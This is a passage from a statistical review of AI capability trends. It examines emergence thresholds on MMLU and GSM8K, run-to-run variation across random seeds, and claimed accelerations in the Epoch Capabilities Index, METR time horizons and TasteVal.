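| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

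The threshold fell by a factor of 23, although the extra training used far less compute than the original training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe emergence as gradually disappearing. The kink may instead have moved toward the left edge of the data, leaving too few models below it to distinguish a hinge from a straight line.

Much of the original threshold on MMLU seems to come from the question format. The usual test lists four options and asks for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried a "cloze" version, which omits the list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability after the question. On this version, newer models had almost no advantage, and scores rose more smoothly with compute. When they rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in the letter format, newer models gained an advantage of 11–12 points that they had not had before.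 Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings.

The multiple-choice format does not fully explain the thresholds. In Du and colleagues' experiment, scores on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. They suggest that MMLU is harder. GSM8K is not multiple-choice, yet it had the same threshold in loss. Practice also moved GSM8K's threshold in compute, but the practice set held about 600,000 mathematics examples, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the style of the test. The case that small models already had the ability is therefore stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K.

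### Two clusters of training runs

Most scaling studies train one model per size. Retraining it with a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data, could give a very different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

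As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, with one exception discussed below. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. A study with one run per size is likely to report something close to the most common score.

To see how the jump arises, suppose a successful model scores 90% and an unsuccessful one 2%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

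| Relative size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| 8 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average score rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 2% to 90%. The developer has a 41% chance of seeing scores fall at least once as size increases, and a 2% chance of seeing all five models score the same. The jump's position is also partly luck, so two developers who each see a clean jump will place it between different pairs of sizes 71% of the time.

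A longer test does not reduce the variation between training runs. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of one model's score is about 1 percentage point, but the middle-sized model's score would vary from one retraining to another with a standard deviation of 44 points. The small standard errors for GPT-3's addition scores likewise apply only to the models that OpenAI trained. Nobody knows how far from 8% a second 13-billion-parameter model would have scored.

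Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over answers. The results still fell into two clusters, so the clusters are not an artifact of exact-match scoring.

They also found clusters on MMLU, using a method that takes less compute than training large models from scratch. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters, and randomly reset its last attention layer and the layer that outputs words. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and exam questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

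- With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near 0%.
- With 10%, some runs stayed near 0% while others reached 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all runs scored at about chance or above.

With the 10% mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about chance or better. The log-probability of the answers was also clustered with this mixture (p < 0.001), although overall training loss was not. But a score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model is not giving a valid letter. The clusters therefore mostly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not, which fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' account of MMLU. Resetting the output layer may also exaggerate the randomness, because that layer produces the letter.

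Larger models can vary more from run to run than smaller ones. On a test of English grammar with 80 runs per size, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. In a counting experiment, the average score first fell and then rose as models got wider. Successful runs improved throughout, but the average fell at first because runs became less likely to succeed. This could explain some of the U-shaped curves in the literature on emergence.

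One threshold in the addition experiment remained after accounting for differences between random seeds. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had at least three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that let a model use information from earlier tokens) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger, so a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

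Even this abrupt change is limited evidence of a gap in the curve, because no model can have a depth between two and three layers. If none of 200 runs succeeds at some size, the true chance of success could still be as high as 1.5%. The counting experiment is stronger evidence for a minimum depth, because one-layer models failed on long sequences at every width, although they were nearly perfect on lengths they had seen in training.

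### Abrupt changes during training

A threshold in model size can also come from a change that happens at different times in different training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. They used five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

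One task was to repeat a string. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct. Some of the smaller models never reached that point, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Because this probability is a continuous metric and the answer is a single token, exact-match scoring of a long answer cannot have caused the jump.

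Suppose the typical learning time falls with model size, and individual runs vary randomly around it by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If every run stops after the same number of steps, as Pythia's runs do at step 143,000, this random timing produces a chance of success that rises with model size.

| Typical step at which the ability appears | Share of runs that have it by step 143,000 | Share if training lasted twice as long |
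|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20% | 81% |
| 143,000 | 50% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99.5% |
| 70,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Doubling the length of training moves the apparent threshold to smaller models, even though the learning process has not changed, so no model size is special in this case.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause. Each attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens. Just before the ability appeared, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Just afterwards, some heads concentrated them on useful tokens, such as the one to be copied. When the researchers transferred the weights of 16 heads from the later checkpoint to the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the improvement. They had picked the heads that helped most individually, so some improvement was expected, but its size suggests that the main obstacle was learning which tokens to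 attend to.

Experiments with artificial data support this. In one, a small model had to predict each cell of a sequence from three neighboring cells in the previous sequence. With 512 cells per sequence, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention toward the right cells, it started learning after about 100 steps.

"Abrupt" in the Pythia results means within 1,000 training steps, which is the usual spacing between checkpoints and covers about 2 billion tokens of text. Each main test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task reached their turning points at different steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The tasks were simple and every model had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the same mechanism applies to frontier models.

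These findings also complicate the idea of a fixed threshold in training loss. Loss usually follows nearly the same path for every seed, so if two runs learn to repeat a string at different steps, they probably do so at different losses. Du and colleagues' three runs might agree so closely because MMLU and GSM8K combine many questions, each with its own turning point.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt change in an even smaller model. They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds. Loss fell smoothly, but the distribution of correct words in the output changed sharply around epochs 230–250 (an epoch is usually one pass through the training text). The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled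 words peaked and then collapsed.

This is weak evidence for a threshold. Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous, but a word counts as correct only if it appears in the training text, so every letter must be right. Steady improvement on single characters could therefore produce a sudden rise in correct longer words, as in the ten-token example. The threshold's location is also unclear, since they link the change to epochs 230–250 in some places and to epoch 350 in another. They trained only one size of model, so the study provides no evidence about thresholds in model size.

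### Exact scale and error on both axes

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the number of layers, parameters and training tokens exactly, so error in measuring scale cannot flatten the slope, round off a corner or create a kink. They can also train models at more sizes near a suspected threshold, with many random seeds at each size, to distinguish a change in the chance of success from a change in what successful models can do. But nobody can afford 200 training runs of a frontier model, so the best-measured thresholds come from the smallest models.

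Even an accurate compute figure can be the wrong measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and included only models with known token counts, so random error should be small. Yet training on 64,000 practice examples moved the MMLU threshold by 1.4 decades. The errors in compute for GPT-4 and GPT-5 had standard deviations of only 0.2–0.3 decades, so differences in training data can matter far more than uncertainty about compute.

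The two studies that fitted curves across many developers' models did not correct for error in the scale measure. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which treats the capability score as exact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for correlated errors among models of the same family, but only in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues knew their model sizes exactly and repeated the training to account for variation in performance.

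An analyst could correct for measurement error in the capability score by splitting each benchmark's questions into two halves, scoring every model on each half, and using the differences to estimate the error variance. The analyst could then use maximum likelihood to fit a hinge and a sigmoid with error on both axes. This would account for luck in the choice of questions but not for practice on the test task, which raises scores on both halves together. To account for practice, the analyst would need to give every model the same practice before testing it.

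## Changes of slope in frontier AI progress since 2024

Claims that frontier AI progress sped up in 2024 are based on plots of performance against release date, not against model size, compute or training loss. Release dates are usually exact, so nearly all the measurement error is in performance. This error scatters the points, which matters a lot when there are only 17.

The best-documented claim of a change in slope comes from Epoch AI, which found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

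### One score from 38 benchmarks

No benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that the index uses to link them. It assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are, which puts all the other models on the same scale.

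Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated every C, D and α together by least squares. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume any trend.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. The published index fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points.

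New benchmark results can revise old scores, but the frontier scores have been fairly stable. Between the data used for the hinge and Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4's score went from 125.8 to 126.2, o3's from 146.8 to 147.1, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 154.0 to 153.1.

### Seventeen records and a hinge

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that beat every earlier score, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro. It then ran a grid search over 5,000 candidate dates to find the one where a change of slope best fit the data.

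| | Estimate | 90% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the kink, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the kink, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the kink | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The hinge has an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a straight line. That difference of 5.2 already accounts for a 4-point penalty for the hinge's two extra parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.2. The p-value is 0.010 from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and about 0.03 from an F test, which allows for the small sample.

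Neither figure allows for the search over dates, which requires special critical values. Davies's method, applied to these 17 dates, gives an upper limit of about 0.04 on the p-value. The kink is therefore significant at the 5% level, but only barely, and only if the errors are independent and equally large. They are not equally large, since the five oldest models account for 78% of the hinge's residual sum of squares (RSS), and Epoch AI itself advises caution about scores from before 2023.

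Epoch AI also reports that the hinge had a lower AIC than the straight line in 90% of resampled datasets. Resampling data that bend will usually produce more data that bend, so this result does not test whether the kink exists.

One of the dates is probably wrong too. The hinge data list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, in May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 data split it into a May version with 127.2 and a September version with 132.7. If the May record belonged to the September version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro among the 17. Refitting the hinge with that change moves the kink from 8 April to about 13 May 2024 and raises the ratio of the slopes to 2.0.

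### April or September?

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the end of the bootstrap interval for the kink.

The confidence interval for the date of the kink depends on the method. Refitting the 17 published scores gives a residual sum of squares of 138 for a kink on 8 April 2024 and 159 for one on 12 September. In Hansen's test-inversion method, that difference gives an F(ψ) of 2.5, below the 90% cut-off of 2.71, so a kink in September is still possible. The resulting interval runs from November 2023 to 20 September 2024, and a cut-off that allows for the small sample extends it to mid-November.

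Forcing the two lines to meet could also explain the early date, if reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster rate. Two separate lines, split on 12 September 2024, have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year and an upward gap of 4.7 points. If every score lay exactly on those two lines, the best-fitting hinge would have its kink around the start of April 2024. A hinge cannot include a jump, so it fits the higher scores after the jump by steepening before it.

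A jump in September would therefore be enough to produce Epoch AI's date, but it is harder to tell from the scores whether there was one. The next table compares several curves for the same 17 models, counting the date of any break as one parameter.

| Curve | Slope, points a year | RSS | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 237 | 48.8 |
| Parabola | Rising throughout | 180 | 46.1 |
| Hinge, 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 43.6 |
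| Upward jump on 12 September 2024, same slope | 8.8 | 161 | 46.2 |
| Two separate lines, split on 12 September 2024 | 8.3, then 13.5 | 133 | 45.0 |
| One slope, with a drop in level after GPT-4 | 15.7 | 89 | 36.1 |

A jump without a change of slope does worse than the hinge. A jump with a faster rate does about as well as the hinge, and its AIC falls to 43.0 if the analyst treats 12 September as known in advance. An analyst cannot tell from the scores whether there was a kink in April or a jump and a kink in September.

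### A pause after GPT-4

The model in the last row of the table fits much better than any other. It describes progress at a constant 15.7 points a year, except for a drop of 16 points somewhere between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The drop is in the fitted trend line, because the frontier is a running maximum and cannot fall. The frontier rose by only 0.8 points in those eleven and a half months, then continued at its old rate, about a year behind its earlier trend.

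The comparison is fair in that the curve and the hinge have the same number of parameters. Even if a jump's location counts as three parameters, as Ninomiya's result suggests, the jump model's AIC would be 40.1, still 3.5 points better. On this reading, progress resumed in 2024 after a pause rather than accelerating to a new rate.

The weakness of this account is its estimate of the rate before the pause, which comes from only five models. Developers released four of them within 97 days, ending in March 2022, and their scores are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122. Excluding models released before 2023 does not solve this problem, because GPT-4 is then the only record holder before February 2024, and a rate cannot be estimated from one model.

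The evidence for faster growth after the pause is stronger. The 12 record holders from Claude 3 Opus onward lie close to a line that rises by 16 points a year. Extended back to March 2023, that line predicts a score of 112 for GPT-4, which actually scored 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Error in GPT-4's score is therefore unlikely to explain why the frontier moved so little in the following year. The index cannot show whether growth since 2024 has been faster than it was before GPT-4.

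### How luck raises a running maximum

A model joins the frontier only if its recorded score beats every earlier one, so a model with a lucky score is more likely to join. If two models have equal ability and independent, normally distributed errors, the higher of their scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. With ten such models, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations.

The bias depends on the number of close competitors and the size of the errors, so a change in either can alter the slope of the curve. A constant bias would only raise the whole curve. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the number of close competitors grows from two to ten over two years. The bias then grows from 1.7 to 4.6 points, which adds about 1.5 points a year to the apparent rate of progress.

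Errors in the index have shrunk, which has the opposite effect. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.5 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for o3. If the number of competitors rose from two to ten while the errors shrank by that much, the bias would fall from 3.1 to 2.3 points and the rate would look slightly too low. Either effect is small compared with the hinge's slope change of 7 points a year.

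A single record score inflated by luck can cause a larger error, because it keeps later models off the frontier. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8 and the June version 121.9, so a running maximum keeps only the first. Some of that difference may be luck. But even 121.9 is 10 points above the later trend line extended back to March 2023, so luck would explain only part of the pause.

### False alarms in simulated data

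Ho and colleagues tested how reliably such a method detects acceleration. They simulated a series of AI models in which capability growth sped up at a known date, and scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a hinge to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the kink exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

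When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

But the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that an acceleration had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

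The high false-alarm rate makes sense because the rule uses the ratio of the two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A few noisy models soon after a supposed break can easily double a slope. The 2024 break has about 20 months of data after it, so it may be less likely than average to be a false alarm.

On the real scores, the method put the break in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. In index points, those rates are about 8.4 and 16.4, close to those in Epoch AI's hinge. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required, so by their rule the method did not detect an acceleration in 2024.

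### Eight curves and four measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) replaced this kind of rule with a test of forecasts. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They ranged from a straight line, which grows slowest, to a hyperbola, which grows fastest and reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were a hinge, a parabola, an exponential, other smooth curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

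Epoch AI tested each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, measured how well they predicted later scores, then added one more model and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a block of days, changed which curve ranked first.

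The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off gain in level and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This is expected, because a parabola can follow a kink closely.

This is better evidence for acceleration than the hinge alone. Epoch AI also addressed the bias of the running maximum by repeating the analysis on the main numbered releases of three developers, whether or not they set a record, and reached the same broad conclusions. However, the pair of lines has an advantage over the other curves, because a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

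WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier. An acceleration there may not extend to other kinds of work.

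### Two trends and a score of 174

By September 2026, Epoch AI had recorded 13 record-setting reasoning models. Their scores lie close to a straight line that rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models.

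The lower rate depends heavily on GPT-4. Refitting the published scores gives 6.4 points a year for all ten non-reasoning models, but 10.8 for the nine that followed GPT-4. The reasoning trend, at 14.2 points a year, is 2.2 times as steep as the first rate but only 1.3 times as steep as the second. GPT-4 belongs in the fit, since it was a real model well ahead of its rivals. But starting the comparison just before a long pause makes the later acceleration look larger than starting just after it.

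Epoch AI also published a 90% band for the next record in each group, combining the uncertainty in the scores with the scatter of models around the line, so the trend could be checked against new models. At first the frontier fell behind the trend. At the end of August the best score was still 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, while the trend line had reached 165.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. For its release date, 9 November, the trend line predicts 167.9, with a band from 164.4 to 173.9. The score is about 6 points above the line and at the upper edge of the band.

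This is weak evidence of another acceleration. Even if the trend is unchanged, a record chosen in advance has a 5% chance of landing above the band, and the most striking of several new releases has a higher chance. Some of the difference may also come from a change of scale, if the score of 174 is from the new version of the index that Epoch AI adopted in November.

A record on the index does not imply a record on every kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

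### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons also grew faster after 2024. When Epoch AI applied its hinge to them, it found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Ho and colleagues note that METR had identified a possible fall in the doubling time that year, from seven months to four. The record horizons in Epoch AI's data give the following rates between pairs of models.

| Period | Time horizon at the start and end | Doubling time |
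|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2023 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months |
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 5.4 to 19 minutes | 8.5 months |
| June 2024 to November 2025 | 19 minutes to 4.8 hours | 4.3 months |

These figures help answer whether progress only recovered from a pause, which the index left open. Growth on METR's tasks also slowed after GPT-4, but the rate since mid-2024 is about 1.5 times the rate before GPT-4, so progress on these tasks did more than recover.

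The size of the acceleration is uncertain because it depends on the last record, Claude Opus 4.5's, which has a very wide interval. Five days earlier, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 162 minutes. If the last period ends with that model instead, the doubling time is 5.5 months, and progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before GPT-4.

In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Its record of 27 hours comes from newer and harder tasks, so an analyst cannot add it directly to the earlier results. Going from 4.8 to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of 4.8 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon a year earlier would have been 2.7 hours, which is well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. At either rate, the faster growth has lasted for more than two years.

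### What the two series share

The ECI and the time horizon agree partly because they measure much the same thing. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). Their formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 index points. Rates of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.5 months, so the ECI trend roughly predicts METR's.

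METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks, so errors due to luck in the choice of questions should be largely independent between the two series. The series share other sources of error. The same releases set most of the records in both, which is why both slow down after GPT-4. Both use S-shaped curves to convert success rates into estimates of ability. Reasoning models do more computation for each answer, so some of the measured gain may come from that extra computation rather than from a more capable network. Epoch AI notes that this extra computation, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models all came within a few months of each other.

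Developers may also train their models for popular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capability separately from benchmarks that developers publicly report and from benchmarks they do not. Scores from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 index points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large (average p-value 0.22). So there is no clear sign of training for particular benchmarks, but the check would not detect training that improves coding and mathematics in general.

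Correcting for one flaw in the time horizon would make the acceleration after late 2024 larger. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the horizon should grow quickly through that range if AI improves steadily. The frontier was in that range from GPT-4 until late 2024, but the horizon grew most slowly then.

### A later break in research skill

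A more recent claim concerns a narrower ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight machine-learning problems, the model under test decides which experiments to run, and a second model, the same for every model tested, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one processor.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that an AI model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

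Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break among 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. They tried each release date that left at least three models on either side, fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after it, and kept the date with the largest F statistic. To get a p-value that accounts for this choice of date, they repeated the whole search on 3,000 artificial series without a break. They then repeated the analysis with the ECI instead of release date on the horizontal axis.

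| | Against release date | Against the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F statistic | 26.5 | 14.5 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Location of the break | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 153.5 points (GPT-5.2) |
| Doubling before the break | every 14.0 months | every 15.7 points |
| Doubling after the break | every 3.0 months | every 4.6 points |
| 95% interval after the break | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 3.1 to 8.8 points |

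Statistically, this break is much clearer than the one in the ECI. Its date is less certain, since 11 December was the best date in only 48% of bootstrap samples, though most of the others placed the break at a nearby release. The acceleration also remained when the two lines were required to meet. However, the search could not have found a break in 2024, because only two of the 17 models are older than the first reasoning models.

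The result depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly each model reached them. That measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

The two measures can differ this much because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that finishes at 95% of the expert's score gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert gets 1, so improving the final score by about 5% doubles the multiplier. The break is therefore better evidence of greater savings in experimental compute than of faster improvement in the quality of models' results.

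### Error in the ECI as a scale measure

The second search uses the ECI as the scale measure, and the ECI has larger errors for older models. These errors could create a false acceleration by flattening the line fitted before the break. They hardly flatten it, though, because the models there cover a wide range, from about 122 to 150 points, and the reliability ratio is about 0.98.

Scores cover a much narrower range after the break. The eight later models in Epoch AI's September data score from 153 to 162, and the reliability ratio is only about 0.75. If the errors are classical and independent, the true line is about a third steeper than the fitted one, with a doubling every 3.5 points instead of 4.6. Adding the three newest models, which are missing from those data, should widen the range and reduce this effect. With or without them, this kind of error makes the break look smaller than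 it is.

Measurement error is also unlikely to have put the models on the wrong side of the break. Opus 4.5, the last model before the break, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.2 scored 153.3. Given their intervals, the chance that Opus 4.5 is actually more capable than GPT-5.2 is only about 3%. Score revisions are a slightly larger concern, since GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in the data used to fit Epoch AI's hinge.

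It is harder to check whether a point on the index represents the same amount of ability across the whole scale. The break would vanish if each point above 153.5 represented 3.4 times as much ability as a point below it. Random error could not distort the scale that much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and would need about 179 for the break to vanish, but its interval ends at 164.4. However, the intervals are calculated on the assumption that the index's S-shaped curve is correct, so they do not rule out a scale that is compressed at the top.
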